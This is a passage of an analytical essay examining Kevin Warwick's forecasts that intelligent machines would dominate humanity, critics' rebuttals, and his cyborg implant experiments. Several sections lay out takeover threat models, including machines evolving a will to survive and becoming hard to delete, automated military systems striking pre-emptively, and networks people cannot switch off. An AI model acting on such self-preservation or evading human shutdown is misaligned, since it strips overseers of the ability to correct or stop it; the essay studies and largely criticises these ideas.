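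Much of his evidence shows only that these things could happen. Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, complained that Warwick and others confused the possible with the inevitable, and in an argument with this many steps the difference is large. Suppose someone thinks each premise is 80% likely, independently of the others. The survival drive and our dependence are separate reasons why people could not switch the machines off, so the argument needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one holds is 96%. It needs all four of the other premises. The probability that everything it needs is true is then

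*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 0.39*.

If each premise has a 60% probability, the combined probability drops to 11%. Either figure would be alarming, but neither justifies Warwick's statement that "we must be ready to face a life of slavery".

### Whether intelligence brings power

Warwick reasoned that people dominate other animals because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. Andrew thought this came close to a tautology, because for most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. By that definition, the most intelligent machines will necessarily dominate, but a machine's skill at chess or arithmetic doesn't show that it is intelligent. Warwick often used such skills as evidence, citing chess programs in 1995 and telling Salon about the speed, memory and logic of computers in 1999. These are signs of intelligence in the ordinary sense,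 but he still had to show that this kind of intelligence leads to power.

Don Braben, who reviewed the book for *New Scientist* in May 1997, also complained that Warwick never clearly defined the idea on which everything else depended. Warwick was still doing this in 2019, when he told Abram that an intelligent machine would make its own decisions and so give us reason to worry, and that a machine that caused no problems could not be intelligent.

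Whitby used the word in its ordinary sense and denied that intelligence is enough to gain power. He argued that the most intelligent or knowledgeable people do not rule human societies, and that academics who suppose they would are being understandably vain. Thomas Donaldson made the same objection in a review for *Cryonics* magazine, which John Grigg summarised on a mailing list in October 1999. Donaldson's example was Rome, where educated Greek slaves served their masters without rebelling and the slaves who did revolt were of lower status.

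These examples weaken Warwick's argument less than they seem to. A Greek tutor and his Roman owner belonged to the same species and had similar abilities, and the owner had the support of the law and the army. Warwick was thinking of a gap in intelligence more like the one between people and cattle, and the more intelligent side has fairly consistently dominated when the gap is that large.

Warwick himself supplied a better counterexample in the 1997 article. He imagined the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power, and remarked that we could probably give it "the concrete wellington treatment" and slip it into the Thames at night. So even an enormously intelligent being can lose to people who outnumber it and have physical force. Warwick accepted that this applied to machines too. He wrote that an intelligent network with no means of acting on the physical world would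 be limited to taking over our banking, stock exchange and trade. That is a great deal of power, but someone would have had to connect the network to the banks, so his case depends heavily on what people choose to hand over.

### Room to grow

Warwick argued that machines' differences from people would be advantages. A network can spread its decision-making over a wide area, and a machine can sense ultrasound, infra-red or X-rays. He did not try to prove that machines would think as people do, and he accepted that they might never be conscious in our way. Andrew thought this approach neatly avoided an old philosophical dispute. Avoiding it was sensible, since a machine does not need to be conscious to outmanoeuvre someone.

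Mark Bishop, a former colleague of Warwick's at Reading, thinks the dispute cannot be avoided. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he argues that computers lack consciousness, genuine understanding and mathematical insight. He concludes that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the same system on its own. His claim about mathematics now looks weak, because AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Whether those systems understand anything is still disputed, but Warwick's argument depends only on what machines can do.

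Andrew had the more practical doubt that Warwick underestimated how flexible and powerful biological adaptation is compared with anything machines had yet shown. Biology did have that advantage over the machines of 1999, and it still has some of that advantage over robots. For AI in general, Warwick's claim that machine intelligence could surpass ours by a different route has held up better than the rest of his argument.

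Even so, Andrew argued that Warwick was wrong to compare machines with human brains alone, because a group of rebel machines would have to defeat people together with all the machines that had stayed loyal. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, writing in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, called Warwick's predictions "grossly exaggerated". Like Andrew, they thought people could use other machines against any that rebelled. They regarded machines as artificial organs that extend what people can do, and considered a rogue machine no stranger a problem than a human maniac.

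This objection is hard for Warwick to answer if machines go wrong one at a time, but it is weaker if they go wrong together. That is quite possible when thousands share a design, because a flaw that turned one against people could turn them all, and few might then stay loyal. Warwick's favourite example of a machine was the internet, a single connected system with no obvious part that would stay loyal. Loyal machines might also be slower than rebels if they had to wait for people to approve their actions.

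### The automatic war

In the book, part of the pressure to hand control to machines is commercial. Andrew picked out its discussion of computer networks that deal directly on the stock market. They pursue a goal, and nobody checks each decision, because that would slow them down. A firm that had a person check them would trade more slowly than its rivals.

Warwick developed his military example furthest. In it, war becomes "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns". A country builds a system that answers an enemy attack by launching missiles or a squadron of pilotless fighters, without human action. He suggested calling it a Strategic Defence Initiative, after the American missile-shield programme of the 1980s. The country then makes the system intelligent, so that it can judge the situation for itself. Such a system might fire before the enemy does, particularly if the enemy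 also has an intelligent system. Since the side with the more intelligent system would win, neither side can let its system fall behind, and neither can switch its system off without leaving itself exposed.

An invented calculation shows why such a system might fire first. Say that being hit first costs a country 100 units of damage, while striking first costs it 40, because some enemy missiles survive and come back. If both sides wait, neither loses anything. When the system estimates a probability *p* that the enemy is about to fire, waiting has an expected cost of 100*p* and striking has a cost of 40, so striking looks better whenever

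*100p > 40*, that is, *p > 0.4*.

The enemy's system is making the same calculation. Each system has to allow for the chance that the other will fire pre-emptively, which raises its own estimate of *p*. A false alarm that raises one estimate from 35% to 41% could then start a war that neither government wanted. People can escalate in the same way, but they usually have time to call someone before they act.

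The danger in this example is easy to believe in because each system does the job its owners gave it, and no machine has to hate people or want to survive. For the same reason, the example supports a narrower conclusion than Warwick's. It ends in a disastrous war between two countries, not in machines ruling over people.

Andrew came to a similar view. He thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting a deliberate takeover, but saw several ways machines could hasten disaster without one, including their use in human wars and people's dependence on systems with undiscovered faults. He gave the example of the millennium bug, then a year away.

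Bishop rejects Warwick's forecast entirely but still worries about armed machines. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are too stupid. His example is from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for postage. If one program always sets its price 1% below its rival's and the other always sets its price 25% above, the price rises by about 24% each round, and a $50 book passes $23 million in about 61 rounds. Bishop fears that autonomous weapons on a tense border could escalate just as mechanically. In 2010 South Korea installed machine-gun robots along its border with the North, although people in a command centre operated them.

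In 2019 Warwick gave Abram a version of the military example that comes closer to a machine turning on its owners. A fighting machine learns from experience who its friends and enemies are, and it may conclude that the people who built it are enemies, or that it has no friends. Warwick said the machine need not be superintelligent or part of an enormous network. A fairly simple machine that learned something unexpected would be enough, and he said he had seen machines do that. This is easier to believe than the 1997 argument, but it is much closer to Bishop's. A simple machine that misidentifies its owners has no prospect of running the world, and it is dangerous because someone armed it too soon.

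### A will to survive

Machines would need a reason to hold on to power. Whitby thought almost every writer on the subject had left this out and had perhaps projected human motives onto machines without noticing. He wrote that dominating people would take much effort, and that we are entitled to wonder why robots would bother. Donaldson and Bishop similarly argued that desires do not come automatically with intelligence, and that a designer need not put in a desire to rule.

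John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman* in April 1997, had found an example of the projection Whitby described. In February 1996 the IBM chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match but lost the match. Warwick suggested that Deep Blue had "let Kasparov win" after showing him that it was the better player. Durant was not sure how seriously to take this. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions, and nothing in that process could have produced a wish to spare Kasparov's feelings. The simple explanation is that Kasparov played better over six games. Durant saw computers as expressions of human power, writing that "we use the machines; they don't use us."

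The Deep Blue remark distracts from Warwick's argument about machines' motives. He expected some machines to change as they modified themselves, and thought that any that developed a will to survive would be harder to turn off. Over time there would be more of them, much as natural selection leaves more animals that avoid danger. He did not claim that every intelligent machine would start out wanting to live.

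The idea works without any machine having feelings. Imagine 1,000 programs, ten of which happen to make themselves awkward to delete, perhaps by leaving copies elsewhere. Every year their owners delete half of the ordinary programs but manage to delete only a tenth of the awkward ones, and they fill the gaps by copying whatever remains. The ratio of awkward to ordinary programs then grows by a factor of

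*0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8*

each year. It starts at 1 to 99, and within eight years the awkward programs are in the majority.

But the owners decide what to delete. If they notice the problem and remove nine in ten of the awkward programs each year, the ratio falls by four-fifths annually and the trait almost disappears. Farmers have bred docile cattle in roughly this way. Warwick's premise therefore depends on people failing to notice the awkward programs or finding them too useful to delete. Whitby was right that a drive to survive is not inevitable, but he was too quick to treat deliberate programming as the most likely source of a dangerous motive.

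Warwick told Salon it was "a complete load of rubbish" that machines only do what their programmers tell them, and pointed to what his Seven Dwarfs had learned. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks programmers can foresee everything a learning machine will do. However, the Dwarfs learned only new ways of reaching the goals they were given.

Warwick also had a second answer to the objection that people could just switch the machines off, and this one doesn't assume that machines have a survival drive. "Imagine trying to switch off the Internet," he wrote in 1997. He argued that it was too big and that people were too dependent on it. He repeated the point to Abram in 2019, when it was more obviously true. But people can stop one system that runs on the internet without switching off the whole internet, just as a city can cut the power to one factory without cutting it everywhere. The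 difficulty is real only when people cannot do without the dangerous system itself.

To address that situation, Whitby recommended in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* using fail-safe mechanisms, keeping people as the final judges of important decisions, and not letting intelligent machines become so widespread that nobody can avoid them. In Warwick's missile example, a country that kept people as the final judges would have a slower defence than an enemy that did not. Whitby was confident that people would make the right choices, but he gave little explanation of why a country would accept that disadvantage.

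### People as livestock

The revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, has a chapter called "In the Year 2050" that describes life under the machines. Jim Fehlinger copied parts of it to a mailing list in October 1999. The machines keep many people as labourers, because they can follow simple orders and climb into awkward places. They castrate these labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers start at age 12 and work almost 16 hours a day. Most are worn out by 27 or 28, and the machines send them to an incinerator. A few wild humans live underground to escape the gas the machines use to clear whole regions. In a later chapter, according to Andrew, Warwick suggests that machines might hunt people for sport or make them fight as gladiators.

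Andrew described this as a worst case. The scenario is strange, because machines able to run the planet could presumably build robots that climb better than underfed teenagers. According to the publisher's blurb for *In the Mind of the Machine*, robots would have practical skills superior to ours, so they would have little need for human labour in camps.

The software developer Hal Finney, replying to Fehlinger, objected that people had already done nearly everything in the chapter to other people, so history gave no reason to expect such behaviour from machines in particular. He wrote that a human dictatorship could behave in the same way, and that intelligent machines might just as easily be the slaves. He thought the only purpose of such a detailed picture was to demonise machines. But Warwick needed to show only that people could not count on kindness from machines, and Finney's examples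 support that a little by showing that intelligence and culture do not prevent cruelty.

The comparison with animals has a different weakness. People treat animals in very different ways, mostly for their own reasons. We farm cows for food, keep dogs because we like them, and hardly think about most beetles. A machine has no use for meat, and Warwick's argument gives no reason why it would want company or gladiators. If the comparison holds, it suggests that how machines treated us would depend on what they needed.

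That could still be very bad for us. People have wiped out many species without meaning to harm them, by using their land for something else. Andrew raised a related possibility, that pollution might leave the Earth better suited to machines than to people. Warwick's 1995 remarks to the British Association are easier to defend than his 2050 chapter. He said we can't rely on intelligent robots being "nice and generous" when we are not nice and generous to less intelligent creatures ourselves.

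### The treaty, and why he carried on

The publisher's blurb for the first edition described a remedy as well as the danger, saying that Warwick "proposes that there is an urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty". The proposal was Warwick's own, since The Irish Times' *Futurist says we may be gone for our chips* reported that he repeated it almost word for word in a talk at the Cork Institute of Technology.

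Warwick seems to have done little to develop his proposal for a treaty. Neither his article of 7 March 1997 nor Andrew's long review of the revised edition discusses one. The blurb and the newspaper's account of the Cork talk don't explain which machines the treaty would ban, who would sign it or how anyone would check compliance. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large factories, but a treaty on machine intelligence would have to limit programs that people can copy in seconds. Someone would also have to decide how intelligent was too intelligent, and the treaty would have to overcome the competition that Warwick thought was driving the whole process. A narrower treaty, covering only weapons that can fire without a human decision, would be easier to define and would deal with his best example.

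In the 1999 Salon interview, Warwick asked whether anything could be done and proposed implants that would connect human brains to machines. When the University of Illinois Press reissued *March of the Machines* in 2004, the book's description no longer mentioned a treaty.

Durant had asked Warwick why he continued with the research if he believed all this. Salon's reporter noticed the same tension. Warwick called it "crazy and stupid" to let machines influence how things are run, then explained how he was making robots more intelligent. He answered, after a sort, that the implants might save people from being left behind, and that something was bound to surpass us eventually because "that's evolution". The first answer justifies research on implants but not on robots that learn. The second would excuse building almost anything, and it fits badly with a call for a treaty.

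Warwick could have given a better answer. In 1995 he had said that intelligent machines would bring enormous benefits in the short term, and robots that bumped into cardboard walls were no threat. A researcher can work on harmless machines while warning about dangerous ones without contradicting himself, provided he has some idea of where to stop. Warwick does not seem to have said where he would stop.

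### His forecasts in late 2026

Warwick's dates varied widely, and he usually described what could happen, not what would. Some of the dates reached the public through publishers and journalists. Tech Monitor, in an undated note citing the Daily Telegraph, reported that he told the British Association that robots could match human intelligence within 15 years and might then decide to destroy us. Marshall's undated profile for the magazine *Computing*, *In half century computers rule world*, gives 2050 as the year by which people could be at the mercy of computers. The publisher's blurb for the 1997 book exists in two versions. In one, robots with a cat's brain power would arrive "soon" and human-level robots could follow in ten years. In the other, cat-level robots were five years away and robots more intelligent than people were 10 to 50 years away.

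The table scores robots separately from AI in general, because the two have progressed so differently.

| Source and date | Forecast | Due | Robots | AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor, 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking abilities | 2045 | Not covered | Met early |
| Connor, 1995 | Machines could begin to take over | 2100 | Open | Open |
| Tech Monitor, mid-1990s | Robots could be as intelligent as people | About 2010 | Missed | Missed |
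| Blurb, 1997 | Robots already have an insect's brain power | 1997 | Wrong, judged by behaviour | Not covered |
| Blurb, 1997 | Robots with a cat's brain power | 2002 | Missed, and still doubtful | Not covered |
| Blurb, 1997 | Robots could be as intelligent as people | 2007 | Missed | Missed |
| Blurb, second version, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than people | 2007–2047 | Open | Ahead of people in much intellectual work |
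| The Irish Times, about 1999 | People can make intelligent robots, which a decade later have "their own intelligence" | About 2009 and 2019 | Missed, on any demanding reading | Several years late |
| Salon, 1999 | Computers match or exceed the power of human brains | 2019–2029 | Not covered | On time |
| Marshall, undated | People could be at the mercy of computers | 2050 | Open | Open |

Warwick's insect claim was about robots he had already built, so readers could have checked it at the time. According to the blurb, his robots had the brain power of a wasp, and he repeated this in Cork. A wasp can fly, find its way home and catch other insects, while a Dwarf robot could roll around a pen without hitting the sides. The claim makes more sense if it refers only to computing power. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay on Ray Kurzweil's website that uses Moravec's figures, puts the personal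 computers of 1999 level with insect nervous systems and below goldfish brains.

The same figures show how unlikely it was that a machine would match a cat within five years. At about 50,000 MIPS per gram, matching a cat's brain of roughly 30 grams would take 1.5 million MIPS, about 15,000 times the power of a 1999 personal computer. Closing that gap would take nearly 14 doublings. Even at the rapid 1990s pace of one doubling a year, five years would multiply computer power by only 32, and the programming would still have to be done.

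According to The Irish Times, Warwick told his audience in Cork that if you could build a robot with the brain power of a wasp, anything was possible. Bishop replies to this kind of reasoning with an argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called it the first-step fallacy. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer to the moon, but climbing trees will never take it there. Dreyfus's warning was sound for robots in the 1990s, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to AI as a whole, because a different method, large neural networks, later brought machines much of the way to human intelligence.

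Warwick's longest-range forecasts have been the most accurate. His 1999 prediction to Salon has proved about right for computers, though the AI models of 2026 that write, program and do mathematics better than nearly everyone have no bodies of their own. His shortest-range forecasts and the ten-year date on the 1997 blurb were the least accurate. The publisher dropped that date from the revised edition within about a year. In 2019, twelve years after the date had passed, Abram asked Warwick whether real artificial intelligence was close. Warwick did not think machines had reached the human level yet, but said they were heading in that direction.

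## Becoming a cyborg as Warwick's way out

In 1997 Warwick proposed a treaty between governments to address the danger from machines. By the end of 2000 he was recommending that people link their brains to computers, so that the intelligence that would otherwise dominate them would become partly their own. They could begin without waiting for governments to sign a treaty. He tried the first steps on his own left arm in 1998 and 2002.

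### When he began to recommend it

Warwick later told this story as if the warning had led directly to the implants. In Mason's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, an interview recorded soon after Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink appeared, he recalled the apocalypse he had described in 1997. He said the only alternative was to take the AI into yourself ("If you can't beat them join them"), and that his own implant had been a step in that direction.

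Evidence from the time suggests that Warwick came to the idea of becoming a cyborg less directly. He did not mention it in his March 1997 article, and Andrew did not mention it when reviewing the revised edition of the book. The implant grew out of a project on intelligent buildings, and Warwick's account of its origins to Abram had nothing to do with saving humanity. He said his department's computer was tracking people as they passed through doorways with smartcards, to study habits such as when they went for coffee. The group also had small glass capsules containing chips, which computer makers used to identify their machines. In 1996 or 1997 he suggested putting one in a person.

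Warwick still kept some distance from the idea in *Microchip Under His Skin*, a Christian Science Monitor article published in September 1998, just after the first operation. He spoke of "a school of thought" that people could keep up with machines by using implants to help their intelligence. He said it had seemed "a bit science-fictiony", but he thought he could go part of the way, so he tried.

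Warwick had adopted the idea himself by October 1999, when he told Salon that he was working on implants "with a view to maybe save the world" and that it was a race against time. In *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of *QI* for Times Higher Education, Sian Griffiths summed up his position by calling cyborgs "our only hope", though the phrase is hers and may overstate his view. The abstract for an October 2001 talk, published by BCS Edinburgh, is more guarded. It credits "many scientists" with the idea that people could stay in control of machines by physically linking themselves to them, and ends with the question of whether this will "provide the answer hoped for".

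One later reference doesn't fit this dating. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) wrote that Warwick believed all human beings will become cyborgs, citing the 2004 reissue of *March of the Machines* and a 2003 work. The reissue may contain new material, or the 1997 text may already have had a passage on cyborgs that Andrew didn't mention, in which case the publisher chose to advertise the treaty instead. Warwick's own citations give some support to the later date. In outlining the debate in *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) cited a 1998 work, presumably the revised edition, for the fear that humankind is at stake, and a 2002 work, presumably *I, Cyborg*, for the view that people may upgrade themselves. Only a comparison of the 1997 and 2004 texts would settle the matter.

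### Nine days with a chip in his arm

The 1998 implant was a transponder, a small chip that answers a radio signal with an identifying code. Warwick (2008), in *Upgrading Humans via Implants*, described it as a glass cylinder 22 millimetres long and 4 across. It had no battery, but picked up enough power to transmit its code when its antenna came near a larger coil carrying an electric current. On 24 August 1998 George Boulos, Warwick's family doctor, made a hole in Warwick's upper left arm, pushed the cylinder in and closed the cut with a couple of stitches.

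The preparations were fairly makeshift. The group tried to sterilise a capsule by boiling it, but it exploded, so Boulos used an oven instead. They chose Warwick's arm for the implant because he could wave it about if the signal was weak. He kept the implant in for only nine days, partly because he worried that the glass might break or move around his body.

During those nine days the computer tracked him through the building, switched on lights, opened his laboratory door and greeted him at the entrance. Warwick (2000), in *Cyborg 1.0*, wrote that the aim was to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant. It could, but the information was one fixed number. The Christian Science Monitor's reporter pointed out that a smartcard in Warwick's jacket pocket would have done the same job, and his department had already been using smartcards for it.

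Warwick accepted this when Boran put it to him for *Where man and machine will meet*. He replied that an implant can send signals from inside the body, so a change in your heart rate, for example, could trigger something outside it. That would be an advantage over a card, but the 1998 chip measured nothing in his body.

The implant did not touch his nervous system either, so his brain was not linked to the computer. Yet Warwick told Salon that after a few days he began to feel close to the computer, and said this was because linking up your brain changes who you are. The feeling presumably came from spending nine days in a building that responded to him, and he could have had the same experience with the card.

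### A hundred electrodes in a nerve

The second implant did connect to his nerves. In 1999 Warwick had planned to use a collar round the nerve fibres at the top of his arm, but he later switched to an electrode array developed in Utah, a tiny square with 100 fine spikes. Researchers had tried it in the sciatic nerves of chickens. Warwick told Abram that to get the arrays he had signed a note saying his group would not use them in people.

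The surgeons practised by firing arrays into meat from a supermarket. About three days before the operation, one of them warned Warwick that he could lose the use of his hand. They also had no good way to remove an array, because about half the spikes tended to break off, and they solved that problem only after the array was in his arm.

On 14 March 2002, in a two-hour operation at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford, surgeons fired an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve near Warwick's left wrist. The array was 4 millimetres square, with spikes 1.5 millimetres long. Wires ran up inside his forearm and came out through the skin about 16 centimetres further up, where he could plug in a radio unit. Selim and Drinkell (2002) reported in *The Bionic Connection* that there were 22 wires for the 100 electrodes, so most of the electrodes were probably never connected. The array stayed in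 for 96 days.

Warwick (2007) explained in a talk that he had used a nerve in the arm because this was safer than using the brain. This limited what he could find out, because the median nerve carries signals for moving and feeling part of the hand, not memories or plans. Any signal the computer sent through the nerve reached the brain by the same route as a touch on the fingers.

The main published results are in Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003), *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*. In one experiment Warwick controlled a robot hand by moving his own. The electrodes picked up his nerve signals, and a computer turned them into commands for the robot. Sensors on the robot's fingers measured force and slip, and the computer sent pulses back into the nerve, more frequently as the grip tightened. Warwick was able to grip an object with suitable force while blindfolded.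 He then controlled the robot hand in Reading from Columbia University in New York, 3,400 miles away according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*. He also steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand to choose the direction.

Warwick and his colleagues found no infection and no noticeable loss of feeling or movement. His response to the pulses improved considerably over the three months. They removed the array because the connection through his skin was wearing out. The only subject was Warwick, a healthy volunteer and the paper's first author, so the results show that this can be done but not how well it would work for other people.

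For the ultrasonic experiment, Warwick wore a baseball cap with distance sensors on the rim, like the ones on a car bumper. With nothing nearby, he received no pulses. As an object came closer the pulse rate rose in a straight line, and it reached its maximum at 30 centimetres. To take invented numbers, suppose the sensors reach 3.3 metres and the maximum is 30 pulses a second. An object *d* metres away then produces

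*30 × (3.3 − d) ÷ 3*

pulses a second, which is 15 for a chair at 1.8 metres and 25 for one at 80 centimetres.

Warwick needed about six weeks to learn to recognise the pulses reliably. He then took only five or six minutes to start using them to sense distance. He could walk blindfolded round a cluttered laboratory, though more slowly than usual, and it frightened him when someone moved an object quickly towards him. His Seven Dwarfs robots had used the same kind of sensor for years to avoid walls.

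The experiment Warwick was proudest of took place on 10 June 2002. Boulos pushed two electrodes into a nerve in the arm of Warwick's wife, Irena. Each time she closed her hand, Warwick felt a pulse. He thought of Alexander Graham Bell's first telephone call and expected a Nobel Prize.

The literary scholar Peter Otto was less impressed. In *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe* (2008), he noted that the signals in the two directions were several minutes apart in Warwick's account in *I, Cyborg*. Warwick described the pulses as "deliciously sexy" and guessed that Irena was having fun, but elsewhere in the book he admitted that she was in pain.

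According to Times Higher Education, Warwick had hoped in 2000 to experience Irena's emotions, but on the day of the experiment he misjudged the most obvious one. Only a count of hand movements passed between them, and a number from one to eight carries three bits of information, as much as three coin tosses.

Otto also complained more broadly that Warwick's dreams not only inspired the research but helped to produce its results and determine what counted as success. This seems right about the pulses, which mattered almost entirely because of what Warwick thought they would lead to. It is less fair to the robot hand, because whether the hand holds an object properly doesn't depend on Warwick's dreams.

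Some bioengineers had dismissed the whole project within days of the operation. In New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002), one predicted that it would contribute nothing to neuroscience. This was too harsh on the hardware, because other researchers later put the same kind of array into the brains of paralysed people, who used it to move a cursor or a robot arm. But those were treatments, and Warwick's remedy depends on enhancing healthy people. He told Abram in 2019 that he knew of no enhancement experiments since his own.

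In 2008 Warwick called better memory and "thinking in many dimensions" realistic benefits of such implants, but none of the results he listed in 2016 involved memory or reasoning. Besides the experiments above, he had changed the colour of some jewellery and influenced a group of small robots. Otto found it hard to see how anyone could get from a baseball cap to the benefits Warwick described, and none of Warwick's measurements show how.

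### Whether a link makes anyone more intelligent

Warwick had a partial answer in *QI*, which treats intelligence as a collection of abilities that different people may weigh differently. On that definition, a new sense can count as an increase in intelligence. But to work as a remedy, it has to give people the same abilities that would let machines dominate them, and sensing how far away nearby objects are will not do that.

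A better link to a computer would save time. Suppose someone asks a machine a hard question. Typing it takes 20 seconds, the machine takes 1 second to answer, reading the answer takes 20 and thinking it over takes 60, for a total of 101 seconds. A perfect brain implant removes the typing and reading, leaving 61. After that, a machine a thousand times faster would save less than one more second, because nearly all the remaining time is human thought. The only way to go much faster is to let the machine do that thinking too, but then the person has handed it the decision, which Warwick had warned against in 1997.

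He might have replied that a brain joined to a computer would start to think differently. He told Abram that our brains impose three dimensions on the world, whereas computers can deal with hundreds, and that a linked brain might understand space in new ways and even find new ways to travel. The nerve experiments support this a little, since they showed that an adult brain can learn to use an unfamiliar signal, but that signal conveyed distance, which brains already understand. Computers handle hundreds of dimensions by keeping longer lists of numbers, which doesn't shorten the distance to the stars. Statisticians already use computers this way without being able to picture the result, so it isn't clear what an implant would add.

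The philosopher Neil Levy doubted that the implant mattered. In *Cyborgs-R-Us*, Levy (2004) argued that people are already cyborgs in a clear sense, because our thinking depends so heavily on the tools around us. He therefore thought neither the fear of cyborgs nor the excitement about them was justified. Levy wrote that there was little need to build a useful tool into the body, since it could be carried or worn. Otto made a similar argument and added that, if tools outside the body count, Warwick was many thousands of years too late to be the first cyborg.

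Warwick considered this view in 2016. He accepted that existing technology may already enhance people and perhaps alter their morals, but thought that things had mostly stayed the same. He expected a real change only when the brain itself was part machine. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it means that both of his own implants count as ordinary technology, like the smartcards and the glasses.

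A deeper link might not keep people in control, either. In 2008 Warwick described a new kind of deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease, in which a computer learns to predict a tremor several seconds ahead and sends a pulse to prevent it. He wrote that its job was "to out-think the human brain" and stop it doing what it normally would. Patients may be very glad of that, but the device shows that a link into the brain can carry commands as well as information, and a person or a machine has to choose those commands.

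The risk grows when the computer is part of a network. Warwick acknowledged in 2016 that a network connection could compromise a person's autonomy, and asked whether it was acceptable for enhanced people to become "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network". People with implants could also give such a network a means of acting on the physical world, which Warwick had thought in 1997 it might lack.

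### Who would be saved

Warwick had been saying since the first implant that if the link made some people as capable as the machines, it would also change what they cared about. In September 1998 he told The Christian Science Monitor that human values and judgements were in danger of disappearing, because people would perceive the world so differently. In the abstract of *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), he calls the potential for cyborgs to act against humanity's interests "an important feature" of the subject.

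He was blunter in interviews. He told Boran there was no point in expecting cyborgs to do a deal with ordinary people and be nice to them, and asked, "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?" He suggested to Mason that people who could communicate by thought would regard speech as "silly noises". He told Scientific American that people without implants would be a subspecies, "just like we have cows now."

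Warwick had used the same comparison in 1997 to explain why people should fear machines. If the way people treat animals is a good reason to fear machines, it is an equally good reason for people without implants to fear cyborgs. Becoming a cyborg would protect only those who did it, and everyone else would have to fear cyborgs as well as machines.

In 1993, Moravec proposed banishing enhanced people to space to protect those who remained unenhanced. Warwick doesn't seem to have proposed any protection for them.

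It isn't obvious that the cyborgs would be saved either. In *Technological Transcendence*, Blake asked whether a person can rationally choose to become a different sort of being. A woman might get an implant to protect ordinary people from machines, and the implant might work but also make her stop caring about ordinary people. She may be perfectly content afterwards, but the operation would have failed by the standards she had when she chose it.

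People do make choices that change their values, such as having a child, and most parents don't regret it. But someone considering it can ask parents what it is like and watch how they behave. The nearest thing to an experienced cyborg is Warwick, and he seems to have wanted much the same things after his 96 days as before. DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002) quoted him, two weeks after the operation, as having no wish "to stay a mere human". According to Otto, three days before the surgeons removed the array, he was already looking forward to the next one.

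So the array in Warwick's arm provides no evidence that implants change anyone's values. This is little comfort for him, because the array was far too weak to protect anyone from an intelligent machine. Warwick himself thought that an implant powerful enough to do that would change people, so one that leaves them as they are probably won't save them.

Warwick mostly answered the objection by saying that people would upgrade themselves anyway. He told Mason that he had a right to upgrade himself, that humans have always sought improvements, and that "some people will get left behind". He compared implants to laser eye surgery, which sounded crazy until it became safe and useful. If almost everybody had an implant, there would be no large underclass, and he said he could see no reason not to give people chips from birth. That would deal with the inequality, but it would take away people's choice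 about having their brains altered and would not address the change in values.

In 2008 Warwick put the objection to his readers as questions. He asked what would be wrong with leaving humans behind as "some kind of sub-species", and finally whether readers who could be enhanced would "have a problem witnessing the funeral of humankind". Otto thought such questions forced a false choice between a fixed human nature and the cyborg, when people have always changed themselves with tools. Otto has a point, but a more obvious fault is that Warwick addressed the questions to the people who would get the implants. He admitted in 2016 that those who wished to remain human "may not be so happy".

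### What he said later

Warwick has kept to both the warning and the remedy. When R.H. (2012), in *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, asked him about intelligent machines acting independently of people, he said he could see no outcome except catastrophe. In Abram's interview on 10 June 2019, seventeen years after he exchanged pulses with Irena, Warwick described two futures. In the good one, people link their brains to AI and to one another and communicate in thoughts and feelings, though he wondered whether they would still be human. In the bad one, people don't form these links, and a network they can no longer switch off makes their decisions and then kills them.

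Warwick had once hoped to have a sensor in his brain by 2015, but in 2019 he still described brain-to-brain communication as something nobody had done. The brain implants that have attracted the most attention in the 2020s are for people with disabilities. One example is the Neuralink device that Noland Arbaugh uses to move a cursor, as Vance reports in *The Merge*.

In an undated interview with DevStyler, Warwick repeated that it was better to have AI acting for you than against you. He agreed that chips like his first one had not become "a major new wave". He thought society was still a little wary of them and that nobody had yet found a vital use for them. He suggested that more people would want one if it got them to the front of the passport queue.

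## Brooks's argument that people and robots would merge

Brooks also expected people to put electronics into their bodies, but unlike Warwick he didn't think anyone had to urge them to. They would start because they wanted to hear, see and walk again, and carry on because they liked the results. Reporters often asked him whether robots would one day decide that people were useless and take over. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, a short contribution to Edge, Brooks (2000) answered that this would never happen, because there would be no "us" to take over from.

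Brooks gave another reason in *Flesh, robots and God*, a February 2002 Salon interview about his new book, *Flesh and Machines*. He said that engineers build robots one after another, and that people will decide along the way what they like and don't like in them. This reason doesn't depend on his argument about implants, since people who stayed in control of their robots would be safe without them. Good enough implants might also keep people safe from robots that nobody controlled, so Brooks needed only one of the two reasons to be right.

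### From cochlear implants to robot-people

Brooks argued that the merger was starting in hospitals. By 2000 thousands of deaf people had cochlear implants, which pass sound to the nervous system as electrical signals, and researchers had begun testing chips in the eyes of blind people. Brooks had recently seen a colleague at MIT who had lost both legs step out of a lift on prototype robotic legs, with the circuit boards, batteries and wiring in full view.

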